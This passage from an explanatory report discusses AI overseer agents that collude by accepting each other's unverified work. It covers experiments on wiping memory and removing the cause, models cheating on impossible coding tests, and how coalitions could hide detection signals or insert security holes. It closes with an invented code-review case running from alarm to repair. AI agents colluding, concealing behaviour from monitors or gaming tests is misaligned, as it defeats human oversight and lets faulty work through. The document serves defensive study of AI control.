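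The difference may come from how much colluders need each other. A seller that is alone in charging a high price sells nothing, but Cahyono's agents could earn points for accepting whatever their partners did. Separating colluders should therefore work best when each depends on the others' cooperation, and less well against a habit that an overseer can continue alone.

The threat of removal can also deter people. In *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo found that excluding colluding bidders from laboratory auctions reduced collusion and bids, and that longer exclusions deterred collusion more. An overseer can respond to such a threat only if it learns of the threat through its prompt, memory or training.

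#### Wiping memory

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history once the reward had stopped. When Cahyono deleted only the past messages, the agents' private reflections or the reasons they had given for their verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Deleting the messages ended it with GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% with Gemini and had no effect with DeepSeek.

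*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a mechanism that could explain this. Deleting a mistaken rule from an agent's memory leaves the records of work done under that rule, and the agent can infer the rule again from those records. An overseer with a record of accepting summaries might likewise conclude that summaries are enough.

A full wipe doesn't prevent collusion from starting again. When the reward stayed in place, both agents in a wiped pair were soon accepting again in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs, 4 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs.

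#### Removing the cause

Cahyono also removed the message limit that had kept agents from sending complete logs, told the agents it was gone, and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. These agents still remembered colluding, but they read the logs and rejected faulty work almost as reliably as agents with wiped memories, which never accepted it.

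This makes a strong case for fixing the cause before putting any overseer back to work, including a new one.

### How far these results apply

All the main results come from one game, and Cahyono used only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might have stopped more easily. A small pilot with GPT-6-Luna on database searches gave a different result. Collusion continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when it stopped with notice.

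The agents also remembered everything, unlike many overseers. In five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono stopped the reward and let the agents remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that, while agents with full memories kept colluding in 18 of 25. Overseers with short memories may stop colluding without a memory wipe.

A more basic limitation is that the habit began as an adaptation to a rule that left no way to accept good work, so Cahyono treats only its persistence as the problem.

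Even so, the colluders were not trying to protect bad work. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if an agent honestly answered "no". The colluders did not lie in any of their 60 answers. When a partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, colluders accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. They seem to have come to regard a summary as good enough evidence.

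Giving a coalition access to the full log would not stop it if its aim is to get a security hole into the software. If its members are copies of one model that acquired this aim in training, wiping their memories would not remove it either. The designer would have to retrain them or replace them all with a different model.

Research on impossible tasks suggests giving overseers a "cannot verify" verdict that carries no penalty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Letting the models stop and flag the task for a person cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These are older models and they worked alone, so the result does not show that the option would break up a coalition.

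### What a false accusation costs

Temporary suspension on moderate evidence is much easier to justify for an AI overseer than for a person. A designer can restore an innocent overseer exactly from a saved copy, while a false accusation can ruin a researcher's reputation. Deleting a memory without a backup, retraining a model or banning it permanently needs stronger evidence.

Replacing a judge because of a false alarm can still make the panel less accurate for the people who rely on it. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with a judge that is right 80% of the time raises this to 4.6%. The replacement may also share the blind spot that caused the false alarm.

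Wiping an innocent overseer's memory can also discard useful experience. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that answers questions about health records. It got 16.9% right with a fixed memory of 100 examples, and 38.9% when it could also save new work that proved correct. When it saved everything, it got only 13.0% right. On two other tasks, saving only correct work added about 10 and 3 percentage points over the fixed memory. Before a wipe, the designer can therefore extract the lessons that hold up on known cases and add them to the new overseer's instructions, but should leave out any lesson about when to trust a particular fellow overseer.

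Punishing innocent overseers can also discourage useful cooperation. If the designer trains on false alarms, reviewers may learn to avoid discussing cases at all.

Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion: restricting an agent to low-stakes work under closer scrutiny, removing it temporarily, and banning it permanently for repeated or severe violations. The first level is a sensible place to start when the evidence is weak, because a falsely accused overseer loses little.

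### Whether to reveal the signal

The designer should tell overseers which rule they broke but usually not how the designer found out. Naming the violation helped with at least one of Cahyono's models. A coalition that knows how it was detected can work out what to hide, and the Japanese firms that Kawai and Nakabayashi warned appear to have hidden the signs that gave them away.

An overseer without memory forgets what it was told about a detection signal once the case ends, unless someone adds the information to a prompt or a shared log. A designer can therefore reveal the signal to a temporary copy of the overseer, see how it adapts, and then delete the copy. Training is riskier because it can reveal a signal even if no one mentions it. If a detector's alarms lower an overseer's reward, training favours any behaviour that avoids the alarms, including better concealment. The designer should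 keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to check the trained overseer.

An independent auditor reviewing the accusation should see the evidence and the test method in confidence, as should the model's developer if its help is needed. Otherwise nobody outside the team can catch a faulty test.

### One case, from alarm to repair

Suppose a company has three AI code reviewers that can see each other's votes and earn points for matching the final decision. Reviewers 1 and 2 run on Model A, and Reviewer 3 runs on Model B. A change enters the software if two reviewers approve it. A monitor flags Reviewer 2 because it keeps writing that it will go along with Reviewer 1's approval. The numbers below are invented.

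The company holds every change that only Reviewers 1 and 2 have approved, and an engineer checks the urgent ones. It saves the logs and the reviewers' memories without telling the reviewers about the alarm.

To check the alarm, the company starts copies of Reviewer 2 from its saved memory and gives them 200 changes with known flaws. The copies miss 46 flaws when they see an approval from Reviewer 1 and 21 when they see no votes. The difference of 25 is about three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be chance. Copies of Reviewer 1 miss about the same number whether or not they see Reviewer 2's approval. Reviewer 2 is therefore deferring to Reviewer 1, and the panel has lost an independent vote even if the two are not colluding.

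Reviewer 2 last passed this test three weeks ago. Since then, the company has merged 600 changes, and in 80 of them Reviewers 1 and 2 outvoted Reviewer 3. An engineer and two models from other developers review those 80 without seeing the old votes, along with 60 of the other 520 chosen at random. They find serious holes in five of the 80, which the company fixes, and in none of the 60. That result is still compatible with serious holes in up to about 5% of the 520, so they then check the riskiest of the remaining 460. They also recheck a sample of the changes that Reviewers 1 and 2 rejected.

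The company suspends Reviewer 2 but does not replace it yet, because a new reviewer could learn the same habit. It then checks which flaws Reviewer 2 missed. Nearly all the extra misses are in changes longer than 2,000 lines, the most a reviewer can open in one case. The rules require reviewers to read the whole change before approving it, but a reviewer that rejected every long change would lose points because the other reviewers usually approve.

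The company removes the reading limit and adds a "cannot verify" verdict, which lets a reviewer send a change to an engineer without losing points. It rewards correct verdicts on planted flaws instead of agreement, and hides all votes until the three reviewers have finished.

Next the company tests the repair on 200 new flawed changes, using copies of Reviewer 2 with the old memory and copies with a wiped one. To make the test harder, it shows both groups an approval from Reviewer 1, which they would no longer see in normal work. The copies with the old memory miss 22 flaws and those with the wiped memory miss 21, so the company keeps the memory. If the old memory had led to many more misses, the company would have wiped everything except the lessons it had checked.

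When Reviewer 2 returns, it handles only low-risk changes for a month. During that time, an engineer rereads a random sample of its approvals, a check the company did not use when choosing the repair. The company also moves Reviewer 1 to a third developer's model because two reviewers on Model A miss too many of the same problems. It records that reason so that nobody later mistakes the change for a finding of collusion.
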